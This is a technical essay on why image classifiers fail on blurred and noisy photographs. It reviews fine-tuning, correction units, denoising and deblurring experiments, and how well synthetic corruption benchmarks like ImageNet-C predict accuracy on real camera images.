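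Real boundaries are not flat, so the paper tested the prediction on actual networks. For each test image, it found the noise level that produced 1 per cent errors, then used an optimisation algorithm to search for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the predicted line. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise of $\sigma=0.08$ produced the answer "miniature poodle" in 0.1 per cent of draws, which predicts a boundary at a distance of 0.246. The search found that answer at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong answer, it found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

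The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. If a network misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy versions of an image, at least half of those versions lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. No design or training method can raise this limit without reducing the error rate in noise.

The flat-boundary model works only for fairly weak noise. If an image is on the correct side of a flat boundary, noise of any strength will push it across at most half the time. ResNet-50 misclassifies 24 per cent of clean images, so even if noise never corrected one of these errors, its error rate could not exceed $24+76/2=62$ per cent. Its average error rate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise is 71 per cent. The rate is higher than the model allows partly because a network with 1,000 classes has many boundaries around each image. Strong noise can also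 push all images towards the same answer, as when ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture "bottle". The bias that ReLU creates would have this kind of effect.

The formula also doesn't apply to blur, which moves an image in a fixed direction instead of a random one. Even for noise, the distance to the boundary describes the problem geometrically but doesn't explain it. The boundary may be close because the network uses fine detail, because its filters amplify noise, or for some other reason.

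### Telling the causes apart

A tester can start with the normalisation statistics, because correcting them needs neither labels nor training. The procedure is to recompute them on several hundred images with one distortion at one severity and then measure accuracy on other images with the same distortion. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the share of the loss that the correction recovers is

$$\frac{A_{\mathrm{corrected}}-A_{\mathrm{distorted}}}{A_{\mathrm{clean}}-A_{\mathrm{distorted}}}.$$

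Recomputing the statistics on clean images should barely change accuracy. A larger change means the sample is too small or has the wrong mix of classes. A network without stored statistics needs a different check. For an image-text model, one can subtract the average difference between distorted and clean embeddings from each distorted embedding, rescale the result to length 1 and classify it again. A large gain in accuracy would be evidence of the shared shift that Bao and colleagues describe.

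Two further tests distinguish the effects of missing detail from those of interference. One removes all frequencies above some limit from clean images, and the other adds noise only above that limit. If the network stays accurate when the frequencies are removed but not when the noise is added, it doesn't need the fine detail, but noise at those frequencies still disrupts it. Smoothing a noisy image before classification should then help. If the removal lowers accuracy as much as the noise does, the network depends on that detail. Repeating both tests with recomputed normalization statistics shows how much of the loss comes from wrong scaling.

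The swap test can then show which filters matter if the tester also restores an equal number of randomly chosen filters for comparison. If restoring the edge filters recovers much more accuracy, the loss comes from those filters. If restoring the random filters recovers nearly as much, the damage is spread through the layer.

By the boundary formula, an image with 1 per cent errors under noise of $\sigma=0.1$ should have 12 per cent errors at 0.2 and 27 per cent at 0.38, ImageNet-C's strongest level. Error rates well above these mean that the flat-boundary model no longer holds. In that case, if the wrong answers are spread over many classes, the image probably has many boundaries nearby. If they are nearly all the same class, the noise has shifted the network's internal signals in a consistent direction, and corrected statistics are more likely to help.

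The gains from different corrections cannot simply be added, because two corrections may fix errors on the same images. Suppose recomputing the statistics raises accuracy by 11 points, smoothing the input raises it by 8, and doing both raises it by 12. Smoothing then adds only one point once the statistics are recomputed, so most of the errors it corrects were part of the scaling problem.

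## What retraining and image restoration recover

A network may score poorly on blurred or noisy images because the distortion removed the information that identifies the object, so that no network could do better. The information may also still be there, but in a form that this network cannot use. Retraining the network on distorted images can settle the question only if accuracy recovers, which shows that the information was still in the images. If accuracy doesn't recover, the information may be gone, or the training may have been too short.

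### Fine-tuning on blurred photographs

Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 from its published weights for three passes through ImageNet, with blur added to some or all of the images. The table shows top-5 accuracy at a scale of 256 for the original network and four fine-tuned versions, named by their training images.

| Test images | Original | Sharp and disk of radius 4 | Sharp and disks of radius 2 to 8 | Disk of radius 8 only | Sharp and camera shake |
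|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Disk, radius 4 | 81.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 67.0% | 87.8% |
| Disk, radius 8 | 61.0% | 66.9% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 73.2% | 80.8% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.3% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

Blurring with the disk of radius 8 had lowered the original network's accuracy by 30 points. Training on a mixture of sharp images and images blurred with disks of four sizes recovered 26 of those points and lowered accuracy on sharp images by only 0.3 points. The network trained only on images blurred with the radius-8 disk did slightly better on such images, at 88.4 per cent. Information removed by the blur can therefore explain at most 2.5 of the 30 points.

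The same network scored 16.1 per cent on sharp images. Missing information cannot explain this failure, because a sharp photograph contains everything needed to produce its blurred version. Unfamiliar image statistics alone can lower a network's accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. Keeping sharp images in the training set prevents this with almost no loss of accuracy. A network trained on both sharp images and images blurred with the radius-8 disk reached 91.0 per cent on sharp images and 87.9 per cent on blurred ones.

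Training on one blur doesn't always help with another. Training on the mixture of disks, which simulate defocus, raised accuracy on camera shake by 12 points but lowered it on horizontal motion blur by nearly 3. Vasiljevic and colleagues attribute the drop to straight motion blur having a direction, which disk blur lacks. Training on camera shake, with 10,000 random kernels that did not appear in the test, improved accuracy on every blur in the table, probably because a curved path has enough in common with both a straight streak and a disk. On this evidence, camera shake is a better choice than defocus for someone who expects several kinds of blur but can simulate only one.

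Fine-tuning also made the network more confident. For images blurred with the disk of radius 8, the average entropy of its class probabilities fell from 3.80 to 1.66. The added confidence was justified on average, because the cross-entropy also fell, from 3.87 to 1.68, and remained only slightly higher than the entropy.

At a scale of 512, where blur had reduced accuracy most, fine-tuning raised accuracy on images blurred with a radius-8 disk from 22.5 to 81.5 per cent, but accuracy on sharp images fell by 3 points. Accuracy on the blurred images was still below the 87.0 per cent at 256, so shrinking blurred photographs helps even a network that has trained on them.

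How much information blur removes also depends on the task. Vasiljevic and colleagues repeated the experiment on segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, and scored the network by the overlap between the predicted and true regions. The disk of radius 8 lowered the overlap from 70.0 to 23.1 per cent, and fine-tuning raised it only to 43.0. The exact position of a cat's outline is much harder to recover from a blurred image than the fact that it shows a cat.

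### How much of the network has to change

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the first three layers of AlexNet and froze the rest. Each image had random-walk motion blur, disk blur and Gaussian noise at once, all at the mild settings described earlier. The distortions raised the top-1 error from 42.9 to 53.1 per cent. Fine-tuning reduced it to 47.7 per cent, undoing about half of the increase, and left the error on clean images at 42.9 per cent.

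They used only 50,000 training images, about 4 per cent of ImageNet, to represent an application with little data. The small training set may have limited the recovery. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, may also have limited it, because it started at $10^{-8}$, compared with $5\times10^{-4}$ in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The remaining loss is therefore weak evidence that three layers are too few. In their tests on small images, retraining the whole network from scratch worked better than fine-tuning when the distortion was strong, and about equally well when it was mild.

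Vasiljevic and colleagues looked for the depth at which their fine-tuned VGG-16 stopped responding to blur. They gave the original and fine-tuned networks sharp and blurred versions of the same photograph and recorded whether each filter's output was positive or zero. In the original network, the two versions produced different patterns at every depth. In the fine-tuned network, the patterns differed in the early layers but were similar by the last of the five pooling layers.

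This is compatible with the success of changing only early layers, because Zhou and colleagues changed the weights of those layers, while Vasiljevic and colleagues compared outputs. An early filter covers only a few pixels, and if the blur has removed the detail there, no weights can make its output the same as on the sharp image. The filter can still pass on the coarser contrast that remains, which later layers can combine into the same features as before. The comparison of outputs used a single example image, so the exact depth may vary.

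### How many distorted images

Four in five training images were blurred in the mixture of disks, but a much smaller share may be enough. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with nine shares of distorted images, from none to all. They used Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur or salt-and-pepper (impulse) noise, and repeated each experiment ten times.

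Most of the gain came from distorting just 5 to 10 per cent of the 45,000 training images, or about 2,250 to 4,500. Under Gaussian blur with $\sigma_b=2$, which is strong for an image 32 pixels wide, the network trained on clean images scored about 20 per cent. Retraining with 10 to 20 per cent of the images blurred raised this to above 80 per cent. Distorting a larger share added little accuracy on distorted images and tended to lower accuracy on clean ones, especially with strong blur.

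Each network was trained and tested on the same distortion at the same strength. Cameras produce blur and noise at many strengths, and covering them all would presumably take more images. The result is still useful for someone who has to collect real distorted photographs, because a few thousand are much easier to get than a whole training set.

### Correcting selected filters

Borkar and Karam kept AlexNet's weights fixed and trained small additional networks, called "correction units", to repair its filter outputs. Each unit was a stack of four convolutional layers. The units were placed after the filters that the swap test had ranked as most affected by distortion, covering 75 per cent of the filters in the first two layers and 50 per cent in the next three. Borkar and Karam compared the units with ordinary fine-tuning, stability training and restoring the image before classification.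 Top-1 accuracy on clean images was 56.9 per cent. The table gives averages over six strengths of distortion.

| Method | Gaussian blur | White noise |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated AlexNet | 23.1% | 23.8% |
| Stability training | 21.6% | 23.1% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 46.0% | 48.9% |
| Correction units | 50.7% | 50.9% |
| Correction units, compressed | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| Restoring the image first | 21.9% | 50.3% |

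(The original caption says that the averages include clean images, but the figures for the untreated network match those given elsewhere for distorted images alone. If the other rows do include clean images, the methods that worked are really a point or two worse.)

The correction units recovered 82 per cent of the loss under both distortions, while fine-tuning recovered 68 per cent under blur and 76 per cent under noise. The units had 2.8 million trainable weights, compared with 61 million for fine-tuning, but they more than tripled the computation for each image. The compressed version is nearly as accurate as the full units and needs only about 5 per cent more computation than AlexNet, so extra computation at test time doesn't explain the advantage. The training may explain part of it, because the units started with a learning rate of 0.1 and fine-tuning with 0.001, for the same number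 of steps. Fine-tuning might have caught up with more steps or a higher learning rate.

Borkar and Karam also checked whether the choice of filters matters. Units on the most affected half of a layer's filters did better than units on the least affected three quarters. This supports their ranking more strongly than the swap test alone, because the units that did worse covered more filters.

Stability training did slightly worse than no treatment. It trains the network to give the same class probabilities for an image with and without added Gaussian noise, and here it changed only the final, fully connected layers. Its failure under noise is odd because it trains on noise. One possible reason is that the convolutional layers, which noise affects first, were not retrained. Another is that the training noise may have been too weak. Its variance was 0.04, which is a standard deviation of 51 grey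 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only 0.2 grey levels if they run from 0 to 255. In the second case, the network would have trained on practically clean images.

### Why denoising worked and deblurring did not

Denoising images with BM3D before classification more than doubled AlexNet's accuracy on noisy images, almost matching the correction units. Deblurring with NCSR slightly lowered its accuracy on blurred images.

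BM3D finds similar patches across the image and filters them together. The noise differs from patch to patch, so it largely cancels, while the shared pattern remains. The filtering also removes some fine texture, but it preserves edges and makes smooth areas smooth again. The filters in AlexNet's first layer then receive roughly the same kind of input as the clean images they were trained on.

Averaging similar patches doesn't help against blur, because all of them have lost the same detail. To undo the blur, a program has to divide each wave by the transfer function. With $\sigma_b=2$ and a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, this multiplies the wave and any error in it by about 140. The rounding error alone, with a standard deviation of 0.29 grey levels, would grow to about 40. A deblurring program must therefore either leave such waves out, which keeps the image blurred, or fill them in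 from a general model of photographs, which may add false edges.

But deblurring can work. Vasiljevic and colleagues applied a different deblurring program to images blurred by the disk of radius 8 and gave it the exact blur kernel. On a subset of 10,000 images, this raised VGG-16's top-5 accuracy from 61.6 to 87.0 per cent without retraining. The version fine-tuned on a mixture of disk blurs scored 87.2 per cent on the same images, still blurred, and the difference could easily be chance.

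The shape of the kernel may explain much of the difference between the two results. A disk of radius 8 and a Gaussian with $\sigma_b=4$ spread light equally far, but at 0.15 cycles per pixel the disk leaves 3.8 per cent of the amplitude and the Gaussian only 0.08 per cent. On the model row of pixels, the signal left by the disk is nearly three times as strong as the rounding error, while that left by the Gaussian is about one-seventeenth as strong. A program given the kernel can therefore amplify the signal left by the disk, but it cannot recover the Gaussian's from the rounding error.

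This explanation is incomplete. Borkar and Karam truncated their Gaussian kernels at two standard deviations, which preserves a few per cent of the fine detail along rows and columns but almost none diagonally. The two experiments also used different deblurring programs and different classifiers. Running both programs on both kinds of blur would show how much each of these matters.

Blurred images can still contain enough information to identify many objects, even when deblurring fails. AlexNet with correction units classified half of the Gaussian-blurred images correctly.

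Both restoration programs also relied on information that a camera doesn't provide. BM3D needs the noise level, and the deblurring program needs the blur kernel. Estimating an unknown kernel from a photograph is hard, so 87.0 per cent is a best case. Deblurring also took about 4 minutes per image on a graphics processor of the time, or about four weeks for the 10,000 test images. Three passes of fine-tuning add nothing to the time per image afterwards.

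### Combining restoration with retraining

Lin tested denoising and retraining, separately and together, using the denoising network DnCNN and four classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). The images were photographs from the 257 categories of Caltech-256, with noise of up to 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale. Denoising the images first improved the accuracy of classifiers trained on clean images. Classifiers trained on noisy images were much more accurate on noisy images than those trained on clean images, but denoising first lowered their accuracy.

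Lin suggests that the classifier's own way of handling noise conflicts with the denoiser. A simpler explanation is that the test images differ from the training images, as they did when VGG-16 was trained on one heavy blur and then scored very badly on sharp images. A denoised image lacks the noise of the training images and some of the detail of a clean photograph, so it is unfamiliar to a network trained on noisy images.

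Lin also used the denoiser without retraining the classifier. Another network estimates how far each pixel of the denoised image is from its true clean value, and the classifier gives less weight to features from areas where the estimated error is large. This method did better than the unmodified classifier at every noise level and better than retraining at low noise levels.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, analyse when processing an image before classification can help. By the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing an image cannot increase the information it holds about its class. An ideal classifier, which uses the exact probability of each class for every possible image, therefore never gains from denoising. They point out that denoising helps a fixed classifier trained on clean images because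 it makes test images more like the training images. They study the harder case, in which the classifier is both trained and tested on processed images.

Their model has two classes, whose examples scatter around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in $d$ dimensions with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction. The classifier estimates the two centres from $N$ training examples per class and assigns a new example to the nearer one. With $S=\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^2$ as the measure of separation, its error rate is approximately

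$$Q\left(\frac{\sqrt S}{\sqrt{1+\frac1N\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)+\frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right),$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds $x$. The processing step reduces the $d$ dimensions to a smaller number $k$ but keeps the direction in which the classes differ, so $S$ stays the same and $k$ replaces $d$ in the formula.

Suppose $S=4$ and $N=100$ examples per class. The error rate is 9.2 per cent with 1,000 dimensions and 3.0 per cent with 100, while the ideal classifier has an error rate of 2.3 per cent in both cases. The processing adds no information, but it removes irrelevant variation that the classifier would otherwise have to learn to ignore from limited examples. With 10,000 examples per class, both error rates are close to 2.3 per cent, so the processing has almost no benefit.

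Turgeman and Tirer prove that, in this model, a helpful processing step exists for any finite training set. They don't prove that any particular denoiser helps, and real denoisers sometimes discard detail that distinguishes classes. Their experiments with denoising and deep networks on standard image sets show trends that agree with the theory. These findings don't contradict Lin's result, because Lin's noise-trained classifiers had not trained on denoised images. A tester who puts a denoiser in front of a classifier should, if possible, fine-tune the classifier on the denoiser's output.

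Denoisers are usually designed to produce an image that is close to the original pixel by pixel or looks good to people, but a classifier can still get such an image wrong. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (Nurko, Benita and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the classification to guide the denoising. One diffusion model produces a clean image, and another produces the class scores that the classifier would have given for the clean image. At each step, each model receives the other's current output, so if the scores start to favor "cat", that affects how the image model restores the fur.

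The classifier stays frozen, though both diffusion models need training. Nurko and colleagues report higher accuracy than with denoising followed by classification, for both images and speech, and describe the image experiments as a proof of concept. An early wrong guess could lead the image model to restore details of the wrong object. The method also takes a lot of computation. In its most thorough form, every step of the score model requires a complete run of the image model, so 50 steps for each would mean 2,500 image updates per photograph.

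### Distortions that were not in the training set

Retraining is most useful if it also helps with distortions that were not in the training data. *Distortion Robust Image Classification using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) tests this for VGG-16 fine-tuned on various distortions. The table shows the network's accuracy on ImageNet, which must be top-5, judging by the figure for clean images. The "all five" network was trained on Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, speckle noise, Gaussian blur and motion blur.

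| Fine-tuned on | Clean | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.6% | 32.5% | 29.5% | 25.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 49.6% | 55.3% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 55.4% | 16.2% | 39.9% | 30.7% |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 75.8% | 54.3% | 30.1% | 27.9% |
| All five | 74.1% | 49.2% | 38.3% | 40.5% |
| Images with weak detail removed | 87.5% | 53.0% | 43.9% | 41.3% |

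Training on noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 23 points and also improved accuracy on the other two kinds of noise, but it cut accuracy on both kinds of blur by more than half. Training on blur halved accuracy on noise.

Results were much better in other experiments. The noise-trained ResNet-50 described in the previous section lost only 2 points on clean images and gained nearly 3 on defocus blur. The noise-trained Inception v3 also improved on average across distortions other than Gaussian noise, although it did worse on fog and reduced contrast.

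The difference probably lies in how the networks were trained. The noise-trained VGG-16 lost 43 points on clean images, so it had largely lost the ability to classify ordinary photographs, and its failure on blurred ones is unsurprising. The noise was also extreme, with a variance of 0.1 to 0.5. On the 0 to 1 scale, that is a standard deviation of 0.32 to 0.71, mostly above the strongest level of ImageNet-C. The blur-trained network is meant to represent the method of Vasiljevic and colleagues, but it lost 37 points on clean images, while theirs lost 0.3. They trained for three passes at a learning rate of at most 0.001, whereas these networks trained for 40 passes at 0.01. A large drop in clean accuracy after fine-tuning therefore suggests that the training went wrong, and poor transfer from such a network is weak evidence about retraining in general.

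The last row of the table is DCT-Net, the paper's own method, which trains on neither noise nor blur. It splits each training image into waves with the discrete cosine transform, zeroes those weaker than a random threshold, and rebuilds the image. Because fine detail is usually weak, this mostly removes high frequencies, and the network learns to classify images without them. It did better on both blurs than the network trained on all five distortions, and nearly as well on Gaussian noise as the network trained specifically on that noise. The comparison makes DCT-Net look better than it is if the other networks were trained badly. The distortions were also not entirely new to DCT-Net, because an image without its weak waves looks a little like a blurred or heavily compressed one.

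Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, add noise inside the network instead of to the image. They used a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. Their method has three steps:

1. Feed the network clean and distorted versions of the same images, and record how the outputs of its second convolutional layer change.
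2. Compute the covariance of these changes, which describes how strongly each output varies and which outputs vary together.
3. Freeze the layers up to that point and retrain the later ones on clean images, while adding random noise with the same covariance to the second layer's outputs.

The later layers learn to ignore the kinds of change that the distortion causes, although they never train on a distorted image. Under fairly strong motion blur, accuracy rose from 30 to 64 per cent. Training with noise of the same total strength but no correlations between outputs left it at 29 per cent, so the gain depended on the correlations. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy rose from 59 to 82 per cent with the correlations and to 70 per cent without them. Since the first two layers stayed frozen, their outputs must have contained much of the information that the original network did not use.

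The gains rarely carried over to other distortions. Noise modelled on motion blur helped with motion blur and hardly anything else, while noise modelled on either Gaussian or impulse noise helped with both. Stronger internal noise lowered accuracy on clean images. Preble and colleagues did not compare their method with direct training on blurred images, which is simpler and needs the same distorted pictures, so the practical advantage of their method is unclear. They left out Gaussian blur because it barely affected their networks, which suggests that recognising a shirt or a shoe at this image size takes little fine detail.

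## Whether synthetic results predict performance on real photographs

Formulas for blur and noise only approximate what a camera does. The differences matter if they change which networks do well or how well they do, and only tests on real photographs can show whether this happens.

### Blur in a real camera

A test kernel usually blurs the whole picture equally, while defocus in a camera depends on distance. Let $F$ be the focal length of the lens measured in pixels, about 1,660 for a frame 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. If the lens has an opening of diameter $A$ and is focused at distance $s$, a point at distance $Z$ becomes a disk with a diameter of about

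$$F A\left|\frac1s-\frac1Z\right|$$

pixels. With a 10-millimetre opening focused at 2 metres, a point 20 centimetres behind the subject spreads over 0.8 pixels and a wall at 10 metres over 6.6. The subject is sharp and the background isn't, or the reverse if the camera focused on the wall.

Motion blur also varies within a single photograph. When the camera moves sideways, an object at 2 metres leaves a streak five times as long as one at 10 metres. When only the subject moves, the background stays sharp. Parts of a subject can move differently, so *Subtle Motion Blur Detection and Segmentation from Static Image Artworks* (2026) combines several motion paths in one synthetic image, such as a straight blur on a face and a curved one on the hands.

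Even a well-focused lens adds some blur, which is often lopsided or stretched and differs by colour. In *Classification Robustness to Common Optical Aberrations*, Müller and colleagues (2023) compared lens blur kernels with disk-shaped kernels of matched strength and found that networks performed very differently on the two. Training on the lens kernels improved a ResNeXt-50's accuracy by 21.7 percentage points on lens blur and 6.8 points on ordinary synthetic distortions.

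Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, made synthetic blur depend on depth. For defocus, they split the scene into layers by distance and blurred each layer separately. For motion blur, they rendered the scene from points along a camera path and combined the views. They compared their defocus on 200 images with the same effect made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial video program. The errors of a network that estimates surface orientation had a correlation of 0.80 between the two versions. The correlation was lower when ImageNet-C's uniform defocus replaced the depth-aware kind. The After Effects blur is also synthetic, so this comparison doesn't show that either version matches blur from a real camera.

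AugMix blends simple alterations of each training image, while DeepAugment passes images through image-processing networks whose internal workings it randomly disturbs. Training classifiers with both methods improved scores much more on ImageNet-C than on the depth-aware distortions, which suggests that tests using uniform distortions can exaggerate progress.

### Noise in a real camera

*Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) explains that raw sensor data contain shot noise, whose variance is proportional to brightness, and read noise. Read noise comes from the electronics and has a constant variance. The camera's processing then changes the distribution of both.

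One of these processing steps, the conversion of light to stored pixel values, makes the noise more like the additive kind. Raising the amount of light $x$ to the power 1/2.2 multiplies small errors by a factor proportional to $x^{1/2.2-1}$, so shot noise, with a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt x$, becomes proportional to

$$x^{1/2.2-1}\times x^{1/2}=x^{-0.05},$$

which hardly varies with brightness. The same step amplifies read noise in the shadows, by about eight times as much at 1 per cent of full brightness as at 50 per cent. Noise of constant strength is therefore a reasonable model for middle and bright tones but probably too weak in dark ones.

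Other steps make the noise less white. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the camera interpolates the other two. If it estimates a missing green value by averaging the four nearest green pixels, the noise in that estimate has half the usual standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise at each of those pixels. Denoising then removes fine grain but tends to leave coarser blotches, and it can smooth away real texture. For the same $\sigma_n$ per pixel, camera noise therefore obscures coarse structure more than white noise does.

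Photographs taken in low light usually have both noise and motion blur. The photographer can raise the ISO setting, which amplifies the signal and makes noise more visible, or use a longer exposure, which lengthens any streaks. Most synthetic tests apply one distortion at a time, so they miss cases where a network classifies images correctly with either distortion alone but not with both. Blurred images made by computer rendering are also incomplete, since *RealVDeblur* (2026), which presents a method for deblurring video, notes that rendered images have no noise and do not go through the camera's processing.

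### Error on real blurry photographs

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic and real blur directly in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They then tested ten networks on these photographs and on ImageNet-C's four scored blurs. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

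| Network | ImageNet-C blurs | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| with pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 59% | 54.8% |
| with self-attention | 62% | 56.5% |
| with adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| with speckle noise in training | 62% | 56.9% |
| with repainted photographs in training | 61% | 56.7% |
| with AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| with DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
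| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 58% | 54.3% |

Every change that improved ResNet-50's performance on synthetic blur also improved it on real blur. Adversarial training was the only change that worsened performance, and it did so on both. The rank correlation between the synthetic and real results is 0.94, and networks more than 4 points apart on synthetic blur kept the same order on the real photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that results on ImageNet-C's blurs track results on real blur, contrary to earlier suggestions that robustness to synthetic distortions has little to do with robustness to natural ones.

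The ranking of classifiers on synthetic blur carries over to real blurry photographs much better than the size of their gains does. DeepAugment and AugMix together lowered ResNet-50's error by 20 points on synthetic blur but by only 7 on real blur. Without the adversarially trained network, which is an outlier, a 10-point improvement on synthetic blur corresponds to about 3 points on real blur. The gains may be smaller on real photographs because some are hard to classify for reasons other than blur, and training against distortions doesn't help with those.

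With 1,000 photographs and an error rate near 55 per cent, the standard error is 1.6 points. Four of the networks have error rates between 54.2 and 54.8 per cent on real blur, so their order could easily be chance, although their synthetic error rates range from 54 to 59 per cent. Nine of the ten networks are versions of ResNet-50. The table is good evidence that large differences in synthetic error within this family also appear on real photographs, but weak evidence for choosing between a convolutional network and an image-text model.

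The photographs have no sharp versions to compare with, so the 58.7 per cent doesn't show how much accuracy ResNet-50 lost to blur. People also chose to upload them, perhaps after blurring some on purpose, and the flawed images from a security camera may look quite different. The comparison didn't include a collection of noisy photographs, so it provides no evidence about white noise.

### Tests with a controlled camera

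For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) showed 2,000 photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one with different ISO settings, exposure times and lens openings, and with the room lights on or off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 captured images.

A synthetic score was misleading in an experiment by Baek, Park and colleagues, who fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with simple digital changes to the training images, such as altered colours. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised its accuracy on the synthetic ImageNet-C from 51.7 to 57.4 per cent but lowered it on the captured images from 50.4 to 49.1 per cent. In a separate comparison without digital changes, replacing half the training images with captured ones raised accuracy on captured images from 49.6 to 55.8 per cent and on ImageNet-C from 51.0 to 51.8 per cent.

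The fine-tuning used only about 1,000 source photographs, which may be too few for AugMix and DeepAugment to work properly. In the same paper, however, a published ResNet-50 trained with both methods scored 61.4 per cent on the captures with manual settings, compared with 50.2 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Its listed training set was also larger, so the two methods may not account for the whole gain.

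ImageNet-ES also tests exposure far more than blur. Between the darkest and brightest manual settings in the test set, the recorded brightness changes by a factor of

$$\frac{16{,}000}{250}\times\frac{1/4}{1/1000}\times\left(\frac{16}{5}\right)^2\approx 160{,}000,$$

so many pictures must be almost black or white. The screen and camera both stood still, so a long exposure could not cause motion blur, and the flat screen had no differences in depth. The result is a warning about relying on ImageNet-C's average for a camera with badly set exposure. It doesn't contradict the findings on real blur.

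Captured images can also be misleading. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed prints instead of a screen to make ImageNet-ES Diverse, a set of 192,000 images. They used it to test Lens, a method that takes pictures with several camera settings and keeps the one the classifier is most confident about. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 of the same source images and photographed them in four ways. The table gives accuracy averaged over 12 classifiers.

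| Images | Automatic exposure | Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Published ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Small prints, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Small prints, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% |
| Large prints, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| Large prints, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Accuracy varied by more than 30 points with print size and zoom, even though the source images and automatic exposure mode stayed the same. Most of the small prints were about 2 centimetres wide, compared with 13 for the large ones. Zooming in on a small print gave an image about 840 pixels wide, more than the original's 500 or so, but accuracy stayed far below that for large prints. The detail was probably lost in printing, so the test partly measured the effect of printing.

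Lens's 20-point advantage on the published images disappeared in all four new set-ups. It also disappeared in a trial with four real objects under three kinds of light, where automatic exposure scored 62.5 per cent and Lens 51.4. These samples are too small to show that automatic exposure is better, but they show that a benefit measured in one set-up may not exist in another, even when a real camera took every picture.

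Tests on street scenes suggest that an average over many distortions predicts real performance better than a single distortion does. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using synthetic distortions and photographs taken in bad weather or at night. The correlation between a network's average synthetic score and its real score was 0.76. For individual conditions, the correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between synthetic brightness changes and real night scenes.

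Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. The averages may therefore agree because some networks are better in general, not because each synthetic effect resembles the real one. The real photographs included no separate sets for blur or sensor noise, so the correlations for those are unknown.

### What a synthetic score can support

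A synthetic test is good enough for choosing between similar networks if the gap between their scores is large. For blur, the results from the ten networks above suggest that a gap below about 5 points is too small to decide. If the leading network was trained on digitally altered images, its lead should also be checked on some captured images, because ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES gave conflicting results for such networks.

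Synthetic testing also helps find the level at which failure begins, because the tester can change one setting and hold everything else fixed. Bergstrom (2023), in *Understanding Image Quality for Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision*, found that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with blur and noise, and that equations for image quality can predict accuracy. Testing a few well-spaced levels is therefore usually enough to estimate the accuracy between them.

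Captured images are needed to predict the error rate in use, set a pass mark and make the final choice of camera settings. They should be photographs of real objects where possible, taken with the camera that will be used, with a sharp, well-lit picture of each scene for comparison. Photographs of 400 different scenes are enough to estimate accuracy to within about 5 percentage points.

### Matching blur and noise to a camera

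For straight motion, the blur length is the speed across the image multiplied by the exposure time:

$$L=vt.$$

An object that crosses the image at 400 pixels per second smears over $400/50=8$ pixels during an exposure of 1/50 of a second. Its speed in pixels per second is $v=FV/Z$, where $F$ is the focal length in pixels, $V$ is the object's speed across the line of sight in metres per second, and $Z$ is its distance in metres. In the 1,920-pixel frame described earlier, a person walking at 1.2 metres per second, 5 metres away, moves at $1{,}660\times1.2/5\approx400$ pixels per second.

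The tester has to convert the blur length to the scale of the network's input. If the program cuts out a 448-pixel square around the walker and shrinks it to 224 pixels, the smear shrinks to 4 pixels. ImageNet-C's weakest motion blur, in the centred version, spreads light about as far as a 10-pixel line, so all its levels are too strong for this camera. The tester should try lengths from about 2 to 8 pixels.

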